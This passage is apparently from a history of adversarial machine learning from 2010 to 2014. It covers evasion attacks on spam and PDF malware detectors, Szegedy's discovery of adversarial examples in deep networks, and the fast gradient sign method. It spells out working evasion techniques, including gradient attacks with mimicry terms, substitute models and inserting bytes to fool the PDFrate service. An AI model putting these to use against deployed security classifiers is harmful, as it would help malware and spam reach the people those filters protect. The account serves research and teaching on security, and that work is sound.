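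The AISec workshops, on artificial intelligence and security, gave the field a regular meeting place. Doug Tygar of Berkeley gave an invited talk on adversarial machine learning there in 2010. The talk became the paper that Huang and colleagues presented at the fourth workshop in October 2011. According to the programme on the bibliography site researchr (2011), Nelson, Biggio and Laskov also presented a paper that year, as did Biggio's Cagliari colleague Fabio Roli. The programme also included papers on computer forensics and on classifying CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

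From 9 to 14 September 2012 the groups met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, though the meeting's reports are dated 2013. Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012) lists 29 participants, including Biggio, Laskov, Nelson, Roli and Tygar. Daniel Lowd, who had worked on good word attacks, also attended, as did Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer, who had studied spam filtering as a game. Participants repeatedly discussed the reluctance of people in security to rely on machine learning at all. They thought that more transparent methods would help, and they called for benchmarks to measure how secure a learning algorithm is.

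The 2013 manifesto *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*, by Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, described the study of learning in adversarial environments as "an emerging discipline". It noted that there had been little research into methods with provable guarantees against attack. It also listed areas outside traditional computer security where similar problems might arise, including plagiarism detection, sentiment analysis and computer vision, the last "particularly in the context of biometrics".

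## Gradient attacks on malware detectors, 2013

By 2010 researchers knew that a few well-chosen changes could get a message past a linear filter. Such a filter is weakest when a handful of features carry most of the weight, as in the maximum entropy filter that Lowd and Meek attacked. Their simple remedy was to spread the weight more evenly, which forces an attacker to change more features. Nonlinear classifiers seemed safer still, because they have no fixed list of weights to exploit. In February 2013 two researchers ran a test on malicious PDF files that appeared to confirm this. Later that year, they and six co-authors showed that nonlinear classifiers were vulnerable too.

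### Spreading the weight

In the six-word filter from the first section, misspelling "refinance" is enough to get the advertisement through. If the three sales words had equal weights of 2⅓, the advertisement would still score 7, but the spammer would have to misspell two of them.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, built this idea into the training of a linear support vector machine. They imagined an opponent who deletes up to $K$ features from each training example, choosing the ones that hurt the classifier most. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and weights $w$, the loss on an example $x$ becomes

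$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w\cdot x + s\big),$$

where $s$ is the sum of the $K$ largest values of $y\,w_jx_j$, the features that contribute most to the correct answer. Training then minimises this worst-case loss plus the usual penalty on large weights. A classifier that relies on a few strong features has a large $s$, so the training pushes it to use others as well.

The researchers compared the method with an ordinary linear support vector machine on handwritten digits and two collections of email, using very small training sets. As they removed more pixels from the test images, the new classifier's error rate rose more slowly. On one author's own email, described by 185 terms, it did better until about 20 terms were missing, after which both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class. The researchers removed features at random, although they had designed the method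 for an opponent, such as a spammer, who removes the features whose loss does the most damage. They also had broken sensors and dead camera pixels in mind.

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed another method for spam filters. It trains several linear classifiers, each on a random subset of the features, and averages their weights. Some subsets lack the strongest words, so the classifiers trained on them give more weight to weaker ones. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, noticed that this closely resembles the random subspace method, a standard way of combining classifiers to improve accuracy. They also warned that evening out the weights may reduce accuracy on unaltered mail.

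Even weights are the right defence only against an attacker who makes large changes to a few features. Suppose an attacker can change a linear classifier's input by $\delta$. The most the score can move is

$$\max_{\sum_j|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\,\max_j|w_j|, \qquad \max_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon\text{ for all }j} w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|.$$

On the left, the attacker can change the features only by a limited total amount and applies all of it to the feature with the largest weight, so the defender should keep the largest weight small. On the right, the attacker can change every feature slightly, so the defender should keep the sum of the weights small, which tends to leave many of them at zero. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) therefore recommends choosing the penalty on the weights to suit the expected attack, and Biggio and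 Roli report that such penalties work much better than the earlier rules of thumb.

### A detector that looked almost immune

In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, Šrndić and Laskov (2013) examined the structure of PDF files instead of the code inside them. A PDF is roughly a tree of objects, and each object has a path from the root. For instance, the path /OpenAction/JS leads to JavaScript that runs when someone opens the file. Their detector checked which of 6,087 common paths occurred in a file.

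They tried two kinds of classifier, a decision tree and a support vector machine with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(x,x_i) = e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2},$$

which is 1 when two files have the same features and falls towards 0 as they grow further apart. The support vector machine missed 44 of 38,207 malicious files and wrongly flagged 10 of about 90,000 harmless ones. It caught more malware than any of the 43 antivirus engines on the scanning website VirusTotal, although that site ran only their command-line versions.

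Šrndić and Laskov presented the detector in San Diego in February 2013, together with several attempts to evade it. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the classifier and could add content to a malicious file but not remove it, since removal might stop the malware from working. The decision tree was so easy to fool that they advised against using decision trees for security. A linear support vector machine took only moderate effort to fool. If the machine counted how often each path occurred, the attacker could find the path with the most negative weight and add it repeatedly until the score fell below the threshold.

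They tried a mimicry attack on the RBF classifier, making malicious files resemble a harmless one. They took the file that the classifier classified as harmless with the highest confidence and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious examples. The classifier missed 28 of these before the attack and 30 afterwards. The paper gives the success rate as 0.025%, although two in 5,000 is 0.04%. The same attack succeeded about half the time against a linear classifier.

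Šrndić and Laskov admitted that they had no rigorous explanation. They guessed that the features an attacker can change are only loosely related to the ones the classifier actually uses, because the two are separated by a "complex nonlinear transformation which is mathematically hard to invert". They also suggested that a classifier might be easy to interpret or hard to evade, but not both.

The inference failed because they had tested an attack that suits linear classifiers. In a linear classifier, adding a harmless-looking path lowers the score by the same amount in every file. An RBF classifier compares whole files, and a malicious file with extra paths may still look much like the original. With the detector's setting of $\gamma = 0.0025$, a file that gains 100 new paths has a similarity of $e^{-0.25}$, or about 0.78, to its earlier version.

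Šrndić and Laskov had called this "the strongest conceivable mimicry attack", but it used only one harmless file and did not account for how the classifier would respond. They had also pointed out that finding the best disguise for a nonlinear classifier is a nonconvex problem, so a search can get stuck before finding it. An attacker can still succeed with any disguise that evades the classifier.

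### Following the gradient

Biggio and Roli recall that the 2013 detector paper led them to ask how to attack a nonlinear classifier directly. An attacker can do this without inverting the transformation, by computing the gradient, which gives the effect of each small change on the score. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) traces the approach to Polina Golland's earlier "discriminative directions" method for kernel classifiers, and notes that previous work on evasion had covered only linear classifiers and those with a convex region on one side of the decision boundary.

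As the first section described, Biggio and colleagues minimise the score $g(x)$ while keeping $x$ within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original. For a support vector machine with the RBF kernel, the score is

$$g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2} + b.$$

Raising feature $j$ changes the squared distance $\|x-x_i\|^2$ at the rate $2(x_j-x_{ij})$, where $x_{ij}$ is the value of that feature in the support vector $x_i$. By the chain rule, the similarity to $x_i$ then changes at the rate $-2\gamma(x_j-x_{ij})\,k(x,x_i)$. Adding up all the support vectors gives

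$$\nabla g(x) = -2\gamma\sum_i \alpha_i y_i\,k(x,x_i)\,(x-x_i).$$

The attacker changes the file against the gradient, which moves it away from malicious support vectors ($y_i = +1$) and towards harmless ones ($y_i = -1$). The support vectors most similar to the file usually have the most influence.

A simple example is a classifier with one feature, the number of times a keyword occurs in a file. It has one malicious support vector with a count of 0 and one harmless support vector with a count of 4. Both have $\alpha_i = 1$, and the classifier uses $b = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. It accepts a file if the file's score is below zero.

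| Occurrences | Similarity to malicious example | Similarity to harmless example | Score | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.50 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 | −0.54 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.90 | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | −0.80 | −0.16 |

The gradient is negative in every row, so an attacker who starts with one occurrence of the keyword should keep adding more, and the file evades the detector at three. The same calculation works with thousands of features and shows which to change first.

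### Staying close to legitimate data

The descent can get stuck partway, but it can also fail at the start if the score is almost flat there, which leaves the attacker with no useful direction. If $\gamma$ were 10 in the example, the gradient for a file with one occurrence would be about −0.0009. The procedure stops when progress becomes too small, so it might stop immediately.

The descent may also end among inputs unlike any in the training data, where the classifier's scores are more or less arbitrary because training did not constrain them. An attacker who has only an approximate copy of the classifier cannot rely on these scores.

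Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term, which rewards closeness to known harmless examples:

$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,y_i=-1} k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right).$$

The sum estimates how densely harmless examples lie around $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this estimate. The kernel is $e^{-d/h}$, where $d$ is the distance to a harmless example and $h$ controls how far that example's influence extends. In the PDF experiments $h$ was 10, so a file 30 keywords away still contributed about 5% as much as an identical one. The term can give the attack a slope to follow where the classifier's own score is flat. However, the attack usually needs more changes with it, because it no longer follows the steepest descent of that score. They called the term a mimicry component, but unlike the February attack, it draws on many harmless files and is used together with the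 gradient.

### A 3 that becomes a 7

To show the attack visually, the researchers used handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They trained a classifier on 100 images to tell 3 from 7 and then altered a 3. Each pixel had a grey level from 0 to 255, and the attack could change the image by a total of 5,000 levels, divided among the pixels in any way. That total is enough to turn about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white.

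Without the mimicry term, the classifier soon classified the image as a 7, although it only weakly resembled one. Adding the term made the final image look like a mixture of the two digits.

The classifier in this demonstration was a linear support vector machine, so its gradient was a list of weights. Biggio and Roli later described these images as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learning algorithms, which contradicts the original paper. The evidence about nonlinear classifiers comes from the PDF experiments.

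### Up to fifty extra keywords

Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, half for training and half for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits. The features were counts of about 100 keywords, as in an earlier design from Cagliari, rather than the structural paths used by the February detector. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none. The team set each classifier to flag 0.5% of harmless files and measured how much malware it missed.

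Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost any malicious file past the linear support vector machine. The attack mostly repeated one keyword, usually /Linearized, until its count reached 100, the maximum the researchers allowed. The RBF classifiers took somewhat more added keywords to evade, but the attack got past them too. In some settings, the attack succeeded much more often with the mimicry term, because gradient descent without it had been getting stuck.

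Neural networks at first seemed much more robust than either, because their scores were nearly flat far from the boundary and the descent could not begin for many files. The attack worked far more often once the researchers added the mimicry term. The networks would have looked safe if tested only with plain gradient descent, because that attack did not suit them. The RBF detector had looked safe in February for the same reason.

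*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, credits these experiments with first showing that nonlinear malware detectors are vulnerable. The experiments still gave some support to the older view, since the RBF classifiers were harder to evade than the linear one. The researchers worked with keyword counts and argued that files matching those counts would be easy to make, for example by inserting comments or extra pages.

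### A substitute trained on 100 files

In a second set of runs, the attacker knew only the features and the type of classifier, and had to design the attack using a substitute classifier. To train the substitute, the attacker collected 100 files, a fifth as many as were used to train the target, and submitted them to the target to get its labels.

Without the mimicry term, disguises made against the substitute got past the target only slightly less often than those made with full knowledge of the target. The substitute did not need labels from the target, because the true labels gave similar results. Keeping a classifier secret therefore protects it much less than one might expect.

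The test conditions were fairly favorable to the attacker, because the 100 files came from the same collection as the target's training data and the substitute was the same type of classifier. Biggio and Roli describe the experiment as the first to show that adversarial examples can transfer, "at least in a gray-box setting".

### Attacking a working service

Šrndić and Laskov (2014) then attacked a harder target, PDFrate, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*. PDFrate was a free online service that scored how likely a PDF file was to be malicious. It used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and the score was the share of trees that voted "malicious". A random forest has no gradient for an attack to follow. The researchers knew 135 of PDFrate's 202 features and could alter 68, about half of which they could only increase.

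This time they changed real files. A PDF reader starts at the end of the file and jumps to an index of its contents, but PDFrate scanned the raw bytes from beginning to end. Text inserted between the index and the end of the file therefore changed PDFrate's features but not what the reader displayed. If a file contained the keyword "obj" five times, inserting "obj obj" made PDFrate count seven. A separate analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious. Anyone who knows about the trick can easily spot the inserted text.

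The researchers trained an RBF support vector machine as a substitute for PDFrate, ran the gradient attack with the mimicry term against it, and uploaded the modified files to PDFrate. They started with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training data, 97 of which PDFrate scored at 100%. After the attack, the median score was 29% if the attacker had PDFrate's training data and 34% if not. In both cases, a service that blocked files scoring above 50% would have let through at least three quarters of the modified files.

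The 34% is surprising because the attack relied on a poor substitute model. The researchers had trained it on 10,000 files they collected themselves. It classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, but it still helped guide the attack.

A simpler mimicry attack also did well. For each malicious file, the attacker imitated 30 harmless files in turn and kept the version that did best against a local classifier. The median score on PDFrate ranged from 28% to 42%, depending on what the attacker knew.

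The gradient attack moved every file far past the substitute's own boundary. Šrndić and Laskov concluded that if PDFrate had used that support vector machine, the attack would very likely have succeeded every time. This was the type of classifier that had looked almost immune in their own tests a year earlier. The two follow-ups refute the general explanation that a nonlinear transformation protects a classifier because it is hard to invert. They do not show how hard the original detector, which used structural paths, was to evade, because neither attacked it.

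They also tested a defence that PDFrate's designers had suggested, adding examples of an expected attack to the training data. It worked against the expected attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% against their own mimicry attack. Retraining on examples of the mimicry attack restored accuracy. Lowd and Meek had also tested their retrained spam filters only against the attack used for retraining.

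Šrndić and Laskov now mainly blamed the features, which measured side effects of malware that an attacker could change at will. They cited Globerson and Roweis in suggesting, among other remedies, that the weight be spread over as many features as possible.

### How far to go past the boundary

Biggio and colleagues gave the attacker a fixed allowance of change and asked for the lowest possible score. Lowd and Meek's attacker of 2005 wanted the cheapest change that got through at all. Side by side, the two problems are

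$$\min_{x}\; g(x)\ \text{ subject to }\ d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{x}\; d(x,x^0)\ \text{ subject to }\ g(x)<0.$$

The first gives a maximum-confidence attack and the second a minimum-distance attack. In the one-keyword example, an attacker who starts with one occurrence and wants the smallest change stops at three, with a score of −0.50. An attacker who may add up to three keywords continues to four and gets −0.80. If the defender then accepts only files that score below −0.60, the file with three keywords is rejected and the file with four is still accepted. The extra margin also helps an attacker who has only a substitute for the detector, because the real detector's boundary may differ from the substitute's.

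Szegedy's group, which found adversarial examples in deep image networks the same year, looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. They wanted to understand what the networks had learned, and were surprised at how small a change was enough. Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples must change the input as little as possible. For testing security, they recommend plotting how often attacks succeed as the permitted change grows, and they argue that minimum-distance attacks show only the average change needed.

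That last argument is too strong. A tester who knows the smallest change that works for each file can produce the same curve by counting the files whose smallest change is below each limit. The maximum-confidence attack does have an advantage when the attacker is unsure where the boundary is, as an attacker with a substitute always is. Neither attack can prove that a classifier is safe, because a gradient search may miss a change that would evade detection, as plain descent did with the neural networks.

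## Szegedy and colleagues find adversarial examples in deep networks, 2013

Christian Szegedy found adversarial examples at Google while trying to build an object detector. Drago Anguelov, who led Szegedy's small team, told the story in *Drago Anguelov*, an episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent. Their director, Hartmut Neven, had suggested taking a network that could already classify pictures and working backwards through it to see which parts of a picture made it detect a cat, and so locate the cat. When Szegedy tried this, the picture hardly changed, but the network now classified it as something else, such as a giraffe. Szegedy spent perhaps two months debugging and found that the same thing happened with the handwritten digits of MNIST.

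Anguelov dates the discovery to "2013 or so", which is probably too late. In an interview for Scale AI's *Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy dated it to 2011 and said he had been too lazy to publish it. Ian Goodfellow, later a co-author, has a 2012 email about the work. Szegedy and Anguelov had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but nothing came of it until Wojciech Zaremba proposed a joint paper on various odd properties of networks. Some of the others then withdrew their contributions, so the paper was mostly about Szegedy's.

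Szegedy, Zaremba and five colleagues posted *Intriguing properties of neural networks* on 21 December 2013. Biggio's group had published its gradient attack on malware detectors earlier that year. Szegedy's group instead studied how deep networks represent what they have learned. Their paper has no threat model and describes no attacker trying to get past a filter.

The name "adversarial examples" comes from this paper, which also uses "blind spots" and "adversarial negatives". Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls coining the name while helping to write the paper. It first meant a natural image with a small change, but Goodfellow now prefers to include any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it succeeds. Goodfellow's photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a vision model labelled only "material", would count because Goodfellow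 was deliberately looking for a context that would confuse such a model.

### Units and directions

The first of the two properties concerns single units in a network's last hidden layer. Researchers often tried to interpret a unit by looking for the images that activated it most. If those images all showed white flowers, for example, the researchers might conclude that the unit detected white flowers. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of the layer's outputs for image $x$. The images that activate unit $i$ most are those with the largest values of $\phi(x)\cdot e_i$, where $e_i$ is a list with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere.

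Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$, which mixes all the units. The images with the largest $\phi(x)\cdot v$ seemed to have as much in common as those with the largest $\phi(x)\cdot e_i$. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and that single units have no special role.

The paper's evidence that single units and random directions have meanings was a set of pictures that looked alike to the researchers. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the paper to a reading group in November 2014. In his slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, he objected that people are very good at finding a common theme in random collections, which weakens the claims about both units and directions.

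### The smallest change that alters the label

The second property surprised the researchers more. Many people hoped that deep networks would recognise an object from a new angle, even though the pixels in the new picture are very different. They took for granted that a network could handle the easier case of a picture almost identical to one it already classified correctly.

To test the easier case, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the closest image to $x$ that the network $f$ would assign to a chosen wrong class $l$:

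$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

Here $r$ is the change to the image, and the last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). This is a minimum-distance attack, like those of Lowd and Meek, except that the attacker knows the classifier's internals and chooses which wrong answer it should give.

The condition $f(x+r)=l$ is awkward for gradient methods, because a label either changes or does not. The researchers therefore replaced it with a penalty:

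$$\min_r\; c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The loss is high when the network thinks class $l$ unlikely and falls as it becomes more confident of $l$. The constant $c$ sets the price of changing the image. If $c$ is very large, the best plan is to leave the image alone, and if it is very small, the image may change far more than necessary. The researchers tried different values of $c$ to find a small change that still produced the label $l$. (They describe looking for the smallest such $c$, but with the formula written this way, the largest one gives the smallest change.)

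For each value of $c$, they solved the problem with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that follows the gradient downhill. It uses a short record of recent gradients to estimate how the surface curves, so it can take better steps than plain gradient descent. The version they used keeps pixel values within the allowed range. Like other gradient searches, it may miss the closest image, so the distances it finds are upper limits on the true minimum.

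### Digits, photographs and cars

They reported that this worked on every image they tried, in all the networks they studied. To measure the size of a change, they used the root mean square difference per pixel,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x'_i-x_i)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $x'$ is the altered image.

For MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues attacked two small networks, each with two hidden layers. One had 100 units per layer and the other had 200. The average changes in pixel brightness were 0.058 and 0.065, or roughly 15 of the 255 steps between black and white. The changes show as faint smudges, but the digit is still easy to read.

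AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet photograph-recognition contest, was much more sensitive. Over 64 photographs, the average change was 0.0065, less than two steps out of 255. In the paper's illustration, the altered photographs look the same as the originals, but AlexNet classified every one as an ostrich. The researchers said they had chosen the photographs at random.

The largest network, QuocNet, had about a billion weights and had learned from some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. The researchers trained a classifier on its last layer to recognise cars, then altered pictures of cars until the classifier no longer recognised them. They gave examples for this network but no measurements. They called the changes "imperceptible" in the online abstract and "hardly perceptible" in the abstract of the paper's final version. The second phrase describes the changes to the digits more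 accurately.

Three of the MNIST classifiers were linear, with no hidden layers, and they had adversarial examples too. The average change needed to fool the most accurate of the three was 0.062, about the same as for the networks. The average was 0.14 for one trained with an extreme penalty on large weights, but that classifier misclassified 20% of ordinary test digits.

### Examples that fool other networks

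The researchers expected the details of each perturbation to depend on the training run, because a network starts from random weights and another run should produce different blind spots. To check, they tested each classifier on digits they had altered to fool the others. The table shows how many of these digits each classifier got wrong. The autoencoder is a network whose hidden layer first learned to reconstruct images.

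| Digits altered to fool | Average change | Linear | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.062 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| 100-unit network | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-unit network | 0.065 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Nothing (random noise) | 0.1 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

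Szegedy and colleagues described the share of examples that transferred as "relatively large", which overstates most of the figures in this table. Still, larger random noise fooled neither network, so something about the pattern of the changes carries over. The digits altered to fool the heavily penalised linear classifier transferred best, fooling each of the two networks nearly half the time. Random noise more than twice as strong as those alterations fooled them only about 5% of the time.

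For a harder test, they split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 digits and trained a 100-unit network on each. Digits altered to fool the first network fooled the second 5.9% of the time, and those altered to fool the second fooled the first 8.2% of the time. These rates were not much higher than the roughly 2% of unaltered digits that each network misclassified. But when the researchers enlarged the same changes to an average size of 0.1, the rates rose to 43% and 27%, while random noise of that size still caused errors on under 3% of digits.

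The figures before stretching are low partly because the minimum-distance attack stops just past the first network's boundary, leaving little margin for differences in the second network.

The transfer results were the hardest to dismiss. If adversarial examples came from quirks of one network or from overfitting to particular training images, a network that had never seen those images should not share them. But all the transfer measurements came from small networks on MNIST. The researchers had no transfer results for AlexNet or any other convolutional network, the type that reuses the same small filters across an image.

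### How much each layer can magnify a change

To see where the instability might arise, the researchers calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a small change. If layer $k$ can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a factor $L_k$, then the whole network $\phi$ satisfies

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x+r)\| \le L_1L_2\cdots L_K\,\|r\|.$$

Each factor is called a Lipschitz constant. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and sets negative results to zero, the factor is at most the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. In AlexNet, this limit was 20 for the first layer and between about 3 and 11 for the other seven. Multiplied together, the eight limits allow a change to grow more than five million times.

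Such growth would require the change to point in the worst direction for every layer at once, which may not happen for any input. A small product would rule out adversarial examples within some distance, but the researchers acknowledged that a large one does not prove that they exist. They suggested penalising large factors during training. Shalizi found the argument unpersuasive because the constant describes the worst case over all possible inputs, while adversarial examples depend on how the network behaves near a particular picture. The argument also does not explain why the examples transfer.

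### Training on the examples

Szegedy and colleagues tried adding adversarial examples to the training data, since these exposed errors that ordinary training left in place. They kept a pool of examples, continually replaced some of them with new ones made to fool the current network, and mixed the pool with the original digits. A 100-unit network trained this way misclassified fewer than 1.2% of the test digits. A network of the same size misclassified 1.6% with an ordinary penalty on large weights, and around 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

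The improvement appeared only when they altered each layer's outputs and trained the layers above on them. Altering the higher layers seemed to help more than altering the images. They called these experiments preliminary and reported only the error on ordinary digits, so it is unclear whether the network had become harder to fool. Shalizi wondered whether the training just moved the adversarial examples somewhere else.

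The method was also slow, because every new example required its own run of L-BFGS. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this as one reason nobody had yet shown that the method beat dropout on a leading benchmark.

### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested why a network that does well on new images can still fail on near-copies of them. They proposed that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of the input space and, like the rational numbers, are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, but so widely scattered that there is one near almost every image.

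A rule for deciding whether a number is positive could be right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A number drawn at random between −1 and 1 is irrational with probability 1, so the rule would get a perfect score on a test of randomly drawn numbers. But there are rational numbers as close as you like to any number, so a deliberate search would find errors near every input.

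This explanation reconciles the two facts and fits the finding that random noise does little harm, but the researchers offered it only as a possibility. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that, although such a strange classifier is possible, the explanation gives no mechanism by which training would produce one.

The comparison with the rational numbers also cannot be literally true. A network's scores change continuously with its input, so if it confidently misclassifies one image, it also misclassifies every image within some small distance. Rational numbers don't fill a region in this way, because every rational number has irrational numbers arbitrarily close to it. The regions of misclassified images could still be tiny, but Gu and Rigazio measured them in 2014 and found them relatively large and locally continuous, according to the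 survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020).

Scattered pockets also can't explain why the researchers' own linear classifiers had adversarial examples, because a linear classifier separates two classes with a single flat boundary, which leaves no room for pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues emphasized this a year later, when they argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers.

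The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial examples are always improbable images. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes one study in which a model of the probability of MNIST images could detect adversarial digits because they were unlikely. But it also cites work by Gilmer and colleagues that found adversarial examples among highly probable inputs. Adversarial examples may therefore often be improbable, but not always.

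### The first readers

The paper reached a wider public in the spring of 2014. In May, mikejuk, a user of the technology site Slashdot, called one of its findings "frankly astonishing" in *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net*, a post that drew 230 comments. In June, Ran Bi, a master's student at New York University, asked in KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* (2014) what would happen if security devices or banks used systems with such blind spots, and whether the human brain had them too. Durusau (2014), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks [Gaming Neural Networks]*, read the paper as a guide to gaming a network. Within months, readers had begun to treat the blind spots as a security problem, which Szegedy and colleagues had not done.

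Shalizi was more interested in what the networks had learned. If two pictures look the same to a person and completely different to a network, the person and the network must judge similarity in very different ways. Shalizi also suggested that the networks might be doing exactly what their designers had asked. Ten million training images are very few for a space with so many dimensions, so wide gaps surround each image, and training does not reward a network for behaving smoothly inside those gaps.

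David Choi, who was in the audience, proposed that the effect might be a general property of high-dimensional spaces, where most of the volume of a solid body lies close to its surface. In a ball with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, 99.96% of the volume is in the outermost 1% of the radius. If the region a network assigns to a class is even roughly like this, most images in it are near a boundary.

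Shalizi also thought someone should try the same thing on a support vector machine, which Biggio's group had done more than a year earlier.

In a December 2014 paper, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune presented images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people but that networks labelled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. Zachary Lipton, a doctoral student in San Diego, complained in the KDnuggets article *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws* that the press had sensationalised both this paper and the 2013 one. Lipton regarded the finding about units and directions as the 2013 paper's main result, and pointed out that someone who chooses the inputs can fool almost any learning method. Logistic regression with thousands of features, for instance, is easy to fool.

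This was right, and the paper's results for linear classifiers already supported it. Lipton also objected that an attacker would need access to the model, which a spammer facing Google's filter is unlikely to get. This objection was weaker, because Lowd and Meek had shown in 2005 that a spammer can send test messages instead, and the transfer results suggested that an attacker could practise on another network.

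In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow too answered what he saw as popular misconceptions, while granting that the mistakes had "captured the public imagination". In *Ian Goodfellow*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled that he first saw adversarial examples as a sign of a big problem with machine learning, and only later mainly as a security liability. Shalizi also remained interested. In *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, a page of references first posted in 2018, he calls adversarial examples the most interesting thing to have come out of the revival of neural networks.

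In 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) named *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which the researchers had presented there in 2014, runner-up for its first Test of Time award. The programme chairs considered papers from the 2013 and 2014 conferences and gave the award to Diederik Kingma and Max Welling for a method of training generative models. ICLR (2024) credited the 2014 paper with helping to start research on both attacks and defences, and stressed the need to know how networks might misbehave in real applications.

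## The fast gradient method and adversarial training, 2014 to 2017

The attack that Szegedy's group used in 2013 ran a slow optimisation separately for each image. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues produced adversarial examples with a single gradient calculation per image. They derived the method from a still-disputed theory of why such examples exist, and the method spread quickly.

### Many tiny changes

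The theory starts with a linear classifier. Suppose an attacker can change each of an image's $n$ values by at most $\epsilon$. This is a limit on the max norm, also written $\ell_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single value. The most damaging change moves every value by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If the weights have an average size of $m$, the score rises by

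$$w\cdot \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w) = \epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n.$$

The largest change to any one value stays the same however many pixels the image has, but the effect on the score grows with $n$.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. Suppose a linear model gives each value a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who shifts every value by 1/255 of its range, which is too little to see, can raise the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, by choosing the right direction for each shift. If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds, the odds grow by a factor of more than 360. The same attack on an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, raises the score by only 0.03. Random noise of the same strength would typically change the photograph's score by about 0.015, because its effects mostly cancel out.

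This explains two of the findings from 2013, that random noise does little harm and that linear classifiers also have adversarial examples. It explains less about the effect of image size, because it assumes that the weights stay the same size as the number of pixels grows. With more pixels, the score of an ordinary photograph can also grow, and the attacker then has to change the score by a larger amount.

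### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves almost linearly near any given image. Designers favour units that respond in a nearly linear way because they make a network easier to train. Let $J(\theta,x,y)$ be the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ with the correct label $y$. For a small change $\eta$,

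$$J(\theta,x+\eta,y) \approx J(\theta,x,y) + \eta\cdot\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\eta$, so the most damaging change has the same form as before, with the gradient in place of the weights:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

They named this the fast gradient sign method. If three pixels have gradients of 0.5, −2 and 0.1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the method changes them by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.1 × (0.5 + 2 + 0.1) = 0.26. The third pixel has little effect on the loss, but it changes as much as the others because leaving it unchanged would not let them change more.

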